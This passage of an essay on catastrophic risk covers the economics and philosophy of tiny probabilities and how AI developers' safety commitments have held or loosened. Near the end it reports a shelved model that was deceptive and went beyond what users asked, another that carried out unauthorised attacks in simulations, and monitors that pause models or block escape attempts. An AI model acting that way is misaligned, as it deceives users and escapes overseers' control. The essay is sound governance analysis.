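William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, objected to treating consumption near zero as infinitely valuable. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the standard formula, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. He thought societies do, and should, accept a tiny chance of extinction when removing it would be ruinously expensive.

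Nordhaus also showed that fat tails alone do not produce an infinite result. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction *c* of its present level is proportional to *c*^*a* when *c* is small. The average value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite as long as *η* is less than *a*. (Nordhaus put the limit at *a* + 1, apparently because he confused two ways of measuring the exponent.) He estimated *a* from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for all large declines but only about 2.4 for the very worst. Both are above 2, a common value for *η*, but the second is not far above it. These were also national collapses, and a global one might follow a different pattern.

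His most useful objection for a decision-maker is that the theorem does not involve a choice between policies. If no available policy could stop the largest asteroids, the danger from them is the same under every policy and should not affect the decision.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that it makes little sense to assume the value of an extra unit of consumption has no upper limit. With a limit, the average of that value is finite even if the distribution of losses has a fat tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify spending more than a fat-tailed one, because it may give a higher probability to losses that are severe but not the most extreme.

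Weitzman had answered this kind of objection in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that adding a limit removes the infinity, but pointed out that the recommended policy then depends on the choice of limit. Nordhaus had warned that people who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over endless possible catastrophes. Weitzman replied that he knew of only about half a dozen serious threats besides climate change, including pandemics, strangelets and runaway computer systems, and that each might deserve its own rough estimate.

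In *Testing the dismal theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) looked for fat tails in estimates of the harm from carbon dioxide emissions. Two of the three economic models they tested did not support the theorem, while the third did when it gave future harm nearly as much weight as present harm. Previously published estimates gave the theorem qualified support. Such a test can show how the models behave in extreme cases, but the models may be wrong about those cases.

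Nordhaus and Pindyck seem right that the theorem gives no reason to sacrifice everything. Weitzman's reply also holds, because ordinary experience provides little information about extreme outcomes, and someone has to choose the limit that replaces the theorem's infinity.

### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Philosophers have studied whether such a limit can be justified. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years. She accepts, and he then offers a hundred years at a probability 0.1 per cent lower. Each swap seems worth taking, but after 50,000 of them she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living past that night.

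Compare a certain loss of 1,000 lives with a 99.9 per cent chance of losing 10,000. The second seems worse, and a 99.8 per cent chance of losing 100,000 seems worse still. If each step multiplies the loss by ten and the probability by 0.999, then after about 20,700 steps the probability is down to one in a billion and the loss is unimaginably large. Someone who accepts every step and ranks her options consistently must prefer the certain loss of 1,000 lives to that one-in-a-billion chance.

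Beckstead and Thomas call this view "reckless", although here it means sacrificing a great deal to avoid a remote disaster. A "timid" person rejects one of the steps because, at some point, she thinks a slightly lower probability makes up for any increase in the loss, however large. The remaining possibility is to accept every step but reject the conclusion, which means ranking A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking risky options has at least one of these three features.

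In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020), the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends following expected value even when the probabilities are tiny. He asks whether to spend $2,000 on preventing one death from malaria or on speculative research with a tiny chance of creating astronomically many happy lives. If the possible number of lives is large enough, expected value favours the research. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) describes the equivalent view about disasters, which is that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

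Wilkinson accepts that this looks fanatical but thinks the alternatives are worse. People who reject fanaticism must turn down attractive trades, and their choices may depend on events they cannot affect. Suppose there is a limit to how bad the world's whole history can be. Evidence of terrible suffering in ancient Egypt would then put the world closer to the limit, so a new catastrophe would count for less, and a regulator's decision about a collider could depend on Egyptian history. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism often don't rank options the way they already know they would if they learned more. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, he later defended the Egyptian argument against objections from Russell and others.

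Always maximizing expected value also has strange consequences. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A person who maximizes expected value would therefore trade their winnings, however large, for another play of the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas show that all reckless theories have similar problems, even those that do not use expected value.

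They also show, under weak further assumptions, that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite gain to any finite gain. The same reasoning applies to infinite losses. If both going ahead and refusing carry some chance of an infinite loss, she would have to compare those two chances and ignore almost everything she knew about ordinary dangers.

### Limiting the loss or ignoring the chance

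Someone who rejects recklessness can cap how much any loss counts. If the cap in the running example is 1,000,000, the break-even probability never falls below about one in a million, so a study may be able to settle the choice.

However, this decision-maker would rather face a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion than a 1.1-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000. She would also prefer an even chance of losing a billion to a certain loss of 600,000, because the limit reduces the gamble's expected loss to 500,000. The limit was meant to make her respond reasonably to remote disasters, but it also makes her willing to gamble with very large losses. Beckstead and Thomas consider this especially implausible for harms such as years of suffering, since each additional year seems as bad as the last.

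Putting a maximum on value also doesn't remove the attraction of long shots. In one thought experiment, a happy society has a well-documented happy past, so the world's value is already near its maximum. One policy would help everyone alive, while another would help only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past were true. Someone who puts a maximum on value might choose the second policy, because benefits count for much more if the past was terrible.

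Another approach is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. The simplest version of this approach gives results that depend on how finely people divide the outcomes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe within a year is well above most thresholds for ignoring a risk. But someone who counts a catastrophe in each second of the year as a separate outcome has about 30 million outcomes, each with a probability of about three in 100 billion, and could ignore them all.

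Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ordering the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a fixed share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. A decision-maker who ignores the worst one in a million and faces a possible loss of 100,000,000 goes ahead if the risk is below about 1.01 in a million. Under ordinary expected value, her limit would be one in 100 million. However large the loss becomes, her limit never falls below one in a million, so analysis can again settle the decision.

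Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would accept a 0.9-in-a-million chance of losing everything for a gain of 1. At 1.1 in a million, a large enough loss would still stop her, as it would stop a reckless person. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold could exclude all the objectionable long shots and no others. Weitzman also objected to treating a probability as exactly zero just because it is small and imprecise.

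If a regulator is unsure which view is right and averages them, the view that counts the loss most heavily can dominate her decision even if she thinks it is almost certainly wrong. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that no loss should count for more than a million, but gives a 1 per cent chance to a view on which this one counts for a trillion. On average, the loss counts for about ten billion, and the break-even probability is about one in ten billion. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who averages over moral views like this, and gives recklessness any chance of being right, must act recklessly. She could handle moral uncertainty by another method, but she would then need a reason to use expected value for uncertainty about the danger and not for uncertainty about morality.

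A public body that sometimes has to approve things probably cannot avoid using a limit or a threshold. It should publish the one it uses and show how the decision would change under others, because a tenfold change can matter as much as years of research.

### Dropping a pencil

Critics complained that Ord and colleagues' reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that a falling pencil has no plausible way to do so. The world therefore seems just as likely to end if the pencil is not dropped, and the expected losses cancel.

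This reply uses the difference between two risks. Write *p*₁ for the chance of catastrophe if the decision-maker goes ahead and *p*₀ for the chance if she refuses. When both are small, going ahead is better if

*p*₁ − *p*₀ < *G* / *L*.

For every story in which dropping a pencil leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which holding on to it does. Someone deciding whether to drop it has no evidence favoring either story, so she can treat the two risks as equal. The same reply works against a critic who tries to block a project by imagining ever larger disasters without explaining how the project would cause them.

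The reply is much weaker once someone has described a mechanism. Physicists could explain how a strangelet from a collider might convert the Earth, and nobody had an equally specific account of how leaving the collider off would destroy the Earth. Leaving it off might deprive people of knowledge that would one day prevent another disaster, but there is no reason to expect that possibility to cancel the danger exactly. With Kent's larger loss, a difference in probability of more than one in ten trillion would decide the choice.

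An action may raise the risk of a catastrophe through one mechanism and lower it through another, but the two effects cancel only if they are equal. Suppose an experiment on a virus adds three in a million to the chance of a pandemic, while the vaccine research it supports removes two in a million. The net increase of one in a million still counts against the experiment. If the vaccine research removed four in a million, the comparison would favour going ahead, and the case for doing so would be stronger the worse a pandemic would be.

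None of these arguments about tiny probabilities justifies ignoring a risk of several per cent. Someone making a single decision who accepts the median AI expert's estimate of 3 per cent from the 2022 forecasting tournament should refuse to take the risk if the loss would be more than about 32 times the gain. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent in the later study of AI forecasters is more than a thousand times a threshold of one in a million. People can reject those estimates, or argue that a particular policy would barely change the risk, but they cannot dismiss the danger just because its probability is small.

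## Whether commitments hold under pressure

A published threshold settles a decision only if people still respect it once the project has become expensive to stop. Scientists, governments and companies have all promised to hold back dangerous work. Few of these promises have been seriously tested, and those that were differed in who judged them and how much people had to give up to keep them.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

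In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. Nobody had shown that either was dangerous. Several signatories had helped to invent the techniques, so the delay meant giving up their own lead.

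The moratorium had no inspectors and no penalties, but no violation is known. Few laboratories could yet do the work, and most of them relied on public funding. A scientist who broke the moratorium could gain little without publishing the results, which would have revealed the breach. The moratorium was also short. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules that grew stricter with the estimated danger. They kept a few experiments off limits. Critics have complained ever since that the people who made these decisions were mainly people who wanted to do the research.

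In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants. By then laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene, and companies hoped to sell the hormone. News emerged in 1977 that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule the NIH had not yet certified. The team had destroyed those clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The NIH began to relax the rules at the end of 1978, after tests and several years of experience had shown no special danger.

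### The nuclear test moratorium

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each declared they would stop testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November, and then all three stopped for almost three years. Each government judged its own compliance and watched the others with seismographs and air samples, which could detect large explosions but not very small ones. Los Alamos ran experiments whose nuclear yield was less than that of a pound of explosive, and American officials decided that these did not count as tests.

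The promise not to test nuclear weapons weakened before either superpower resumed testing. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, a pace that required long preparation. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet explosion.

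In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. None of the three has tested a weapon above ground since. Rivals could easily detect a breach of this ban, and the governments have kept it far longer than they kept their declarations of 1958.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

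Anthropic's policy, first published in September 2023, provides the most detailed record of how an AI developer's if-then commitments have changed. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards required for models with certain dangerous capabilities. If a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready, the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

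The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company both loosened and tightened the policy along the way.

| Version | Loosened | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now prompted more tests, not stronger safeguards. Anthropic could wait six months between full tests instead of three. | A threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research |
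| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic no longer had to define the next level's tests before building models at the present level. | A threshold for models that help state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The main security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer promised to hold back whatever its rivals did. | Regular risk reports, public safety goals and some outside review |
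| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Anthropic had to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, not to all regular staff. | A trust that oversees the company could demand outside reviews and had to approve the reviewers. |

Some of the early changes followed small breaches. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests to avoid rushed work. The May 2025 change came in the same month that the company first applied the security standard in question. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users, not from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may be right, but a company about to meet a standard is poorly placed to judge which parts of it are unnecessary.

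Version 3.0 made the largest change, for which Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but this was not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for later levels, such as security against the most capable states.

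Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that its newest model did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. It thus rewrote the policy when the old one was close to requiring more of it. Anthropic presented the timing as a virtue because it was restructuring the policy openly before reaching the higher levels. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

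Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, although PC Gamer reported that the company's policy no longer explicitly referred to pausing. Both situations involve a model that could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that seems to be causing AI progress to double in speed. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

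Neither promise applies if several developers are closely matched and one of them is careless, which may be the most dangerous case. If four competitors each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, there would be only a 24 per cent chance that all four could. In other situations Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause but has not promised one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. The board and the trust must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

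Critics replied that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on its rivals, it could have said so at the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. But the early versions did contain exceptions. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state. A footnote added in 2024 let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The exception for competitors later became a central principle of the policy. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026.

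### The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading developers also let their promises depend, to different degrees, on what competitors do. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What calls for a halt | A model that can automate AI research, in the two situations above | A "critical" capability halts development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A critical capability blocks general release until the company approves a safety argument |
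| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| If a rival is less careful | No delay required | May lower its safeguards, under conditions | May not follow the framework |

OpenAI's exception is the narrowest. To use it, the company must first confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote only that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it extended its safety reviews to some large internal uses of its models. All three companies judge for themselves whether their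 triggers have occurred and whether their exceptions apply.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI came close to its highest threshold in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI also stopped certain training for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. OpenAI acted on suspicion, which is the purpose of a buffer, but it also wrote the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them.

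The company added new monitoring tools that leave less room to reconsider. According to Fortune (2026), the tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and pause the model automatically if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. Such controls have an observable trigger and a fixed response, but they stop only a single task or model, not a company's whole programme.

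On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two tests of staying within its authority and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

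This restraint had visible drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The harm was limited, because OpenAI kept the underlying model for use in later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Releasing the scrapped version could also have cost OpenAI money, since investors had been reacting badly to reports of unsafe models.

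The episode shows that OpenAI had a standard that a nearly finished product could fail, but it is weaker evidence of how high that standard was. On the day OpenAI shelved the model, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one deciding, since its competitors have strong incentives to decide differently.

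### Whether one developer's slowdown could backfire

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a plan to slow or pause AI development if systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported its warning that a slowdown by one developer could backfire if less cautious ones continued. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mainly change who led the field. A credible slowdown would need several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic considered this harder than arms control, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and whoever secretly continued could take the lead.

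Whether a pause increases the risk of catastrophe depends on how much of its lead the developer loses by pausing. Suppose a careful developer has an 80 per cent chance of being the first to build a very powerful system, with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe if it is first. A careless rival has the other 20 per cent chance, with a 10 per cent risk if it is first. The total risk is then 6 per cent. A pause would let the careful developer cut its own risk to 3 per cent, but would make the rival more likely to be first.

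| Chance that the rival is first after the pause | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 30% | 5.1% |
| 43% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 6.5% |

With these numbers, the pause helps as long as the rival's chance stays below about 43 per cent. A short pause by a company with a comfortable lead would probably meet this condition, but a long pause by a company that is barely ahead would not. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a pause persuades others to follow, though that did not happen immediately in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted only days before OpenAI's announcement that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

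On 30 November, however, Anthropic announced a delay of its own, having put off training its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 further employees from building models to safety and security work, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's chief executive called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no security incident had prompted the decision.

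The delay is consistent with the June position, which opposed stopping alone until the danger had passed but did not rule out every short delay. It does show that a company can slow down a little without waiting for a treaty.

### Learning or yielding

A company or regulator that revises a commitment may have learned something or given in to pressure. The recombinant DNA rules are a fairly clear case of learning, because officials relaxed them after gathering evidence about the danger. The Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing is a clear case of giving in to pressure, because nothing it learned between 1958 and 1961 had made the tests safer.

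Anthropic has revised its commitments for mixed reasons. In 2024 it judged that a limited ability to operate independently was not dangerous enough to require its stronger safeguards. It introduced version 3.0 partly because it had learned that its tests could not give clear answers. But unclear tests are a reason to widen the margin of safety, and Anthropic had previously applied safeguards early in doubtful cases. It stopped promising to halt unilaterally because of what it expected competitors and governments to do.

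A change in rivals' behaviour can be a good reason to change a plan. Some promoters of these policies also said later that a large voluntary pause had never been one of their main aims. But competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and the original promise gave less protection against it than the wording suggested.

Better evidence would come from promises that require a company to give something up. Anthropic has met some of its public goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 it completed a system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. That suggests competence, but the goal did not require Anthropic to give up a product. The six-week delay is more relevant, although the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement.

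Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to revise its commitments because it learns or because it yields to pressure. If a learning company would delay a model 60 per cent of the time and a yielding one 20 per cent, seeing a delay raises the probability that the company is learning to 75 per cent. If investors reward the delay, a yielding company might delay half the time, and the probability rises only to about 55 per cent.

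The direction and timing of changes also help show whether a company is learning or yielding to pressure. If it mostly loosens rules just before they become expensive to follow, that suggests it is yielding, because a company that was learning would sometimes tighten them. Anthropic could make its January decision more informative by publishing beforehand which results would end the delay and which would extend it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

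### Making a commitment enforceable

A law can give the judgement to someone outside the company and also bind its domestic competitors, which would remove much of the reason for escape clauses. Existing laws do part of this. Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may still replace its framework with a weaker one, without penalty, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union has had stronger powers since August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

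Members of the US Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. The news site Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What it would change |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets up evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
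| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, a long time if the important decisions fall within the next two years.

The burden of proof matters as much as the power to stop a model. A bill that Anthropic circulated privately, and that leaked in October, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Under deep uncertainty, a regulator who has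 to prove danger will usually lose. The MONITOR Act would put the burden on developers instead, so, like the Wingspread statement, it would need a standard of proof that developers could meet.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, has since asked for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and limits on the pace of AI development and the use of AI to build its own successors. One limit would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait in the meantime. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points, but considers the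 safety standards that Anthropic sets for others to follow "woefully inadequate".

No American law would bind developers in China, just as the declarations of 1958 did not bind France. Lifland thinks safety requires slowing down for many years, and he argues that the United States does not have a big enough lead to do that, so it would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about an agreement, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without letting the United States fall behind.
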